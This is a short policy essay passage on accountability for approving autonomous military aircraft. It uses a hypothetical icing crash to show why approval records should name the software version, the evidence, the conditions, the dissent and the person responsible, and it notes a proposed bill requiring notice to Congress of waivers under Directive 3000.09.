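Suppose the invented aircraft ices up over Norway and crashes into a farmhouse. Its trials included 299 flights without a failure, only nine of them in ice. If the licence excluded icing, the commander who sent the aircraft there should answer for the crash. If it allowed icing, the official who signed it should explain why nine flights seemed enough. If the testers' summary left out how few there were, the testers have to explain the omission. If an engineer changed the planner the night before, investigators also need to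 know who released the new version and what they compared it with.

Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the approval records the software version, the evidence, the conditions and the person responsible for each claim. It should also record any dissent. An approving official shouldn't be held responsible for every accident, because an aircraft with a failure rate of 1 per cent will fail on average once in 100 missions even if everyone did their job. Investigators should instead judge the official on whether a careful person would have signed on the evidence available that day.

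The Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons are not public, so hardly anyone outside the Pentagon can question them. A bill in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, giving the reason and expected duration. Congress would learn when officials had skipped a review, but not the outcomes of the reviews they held.
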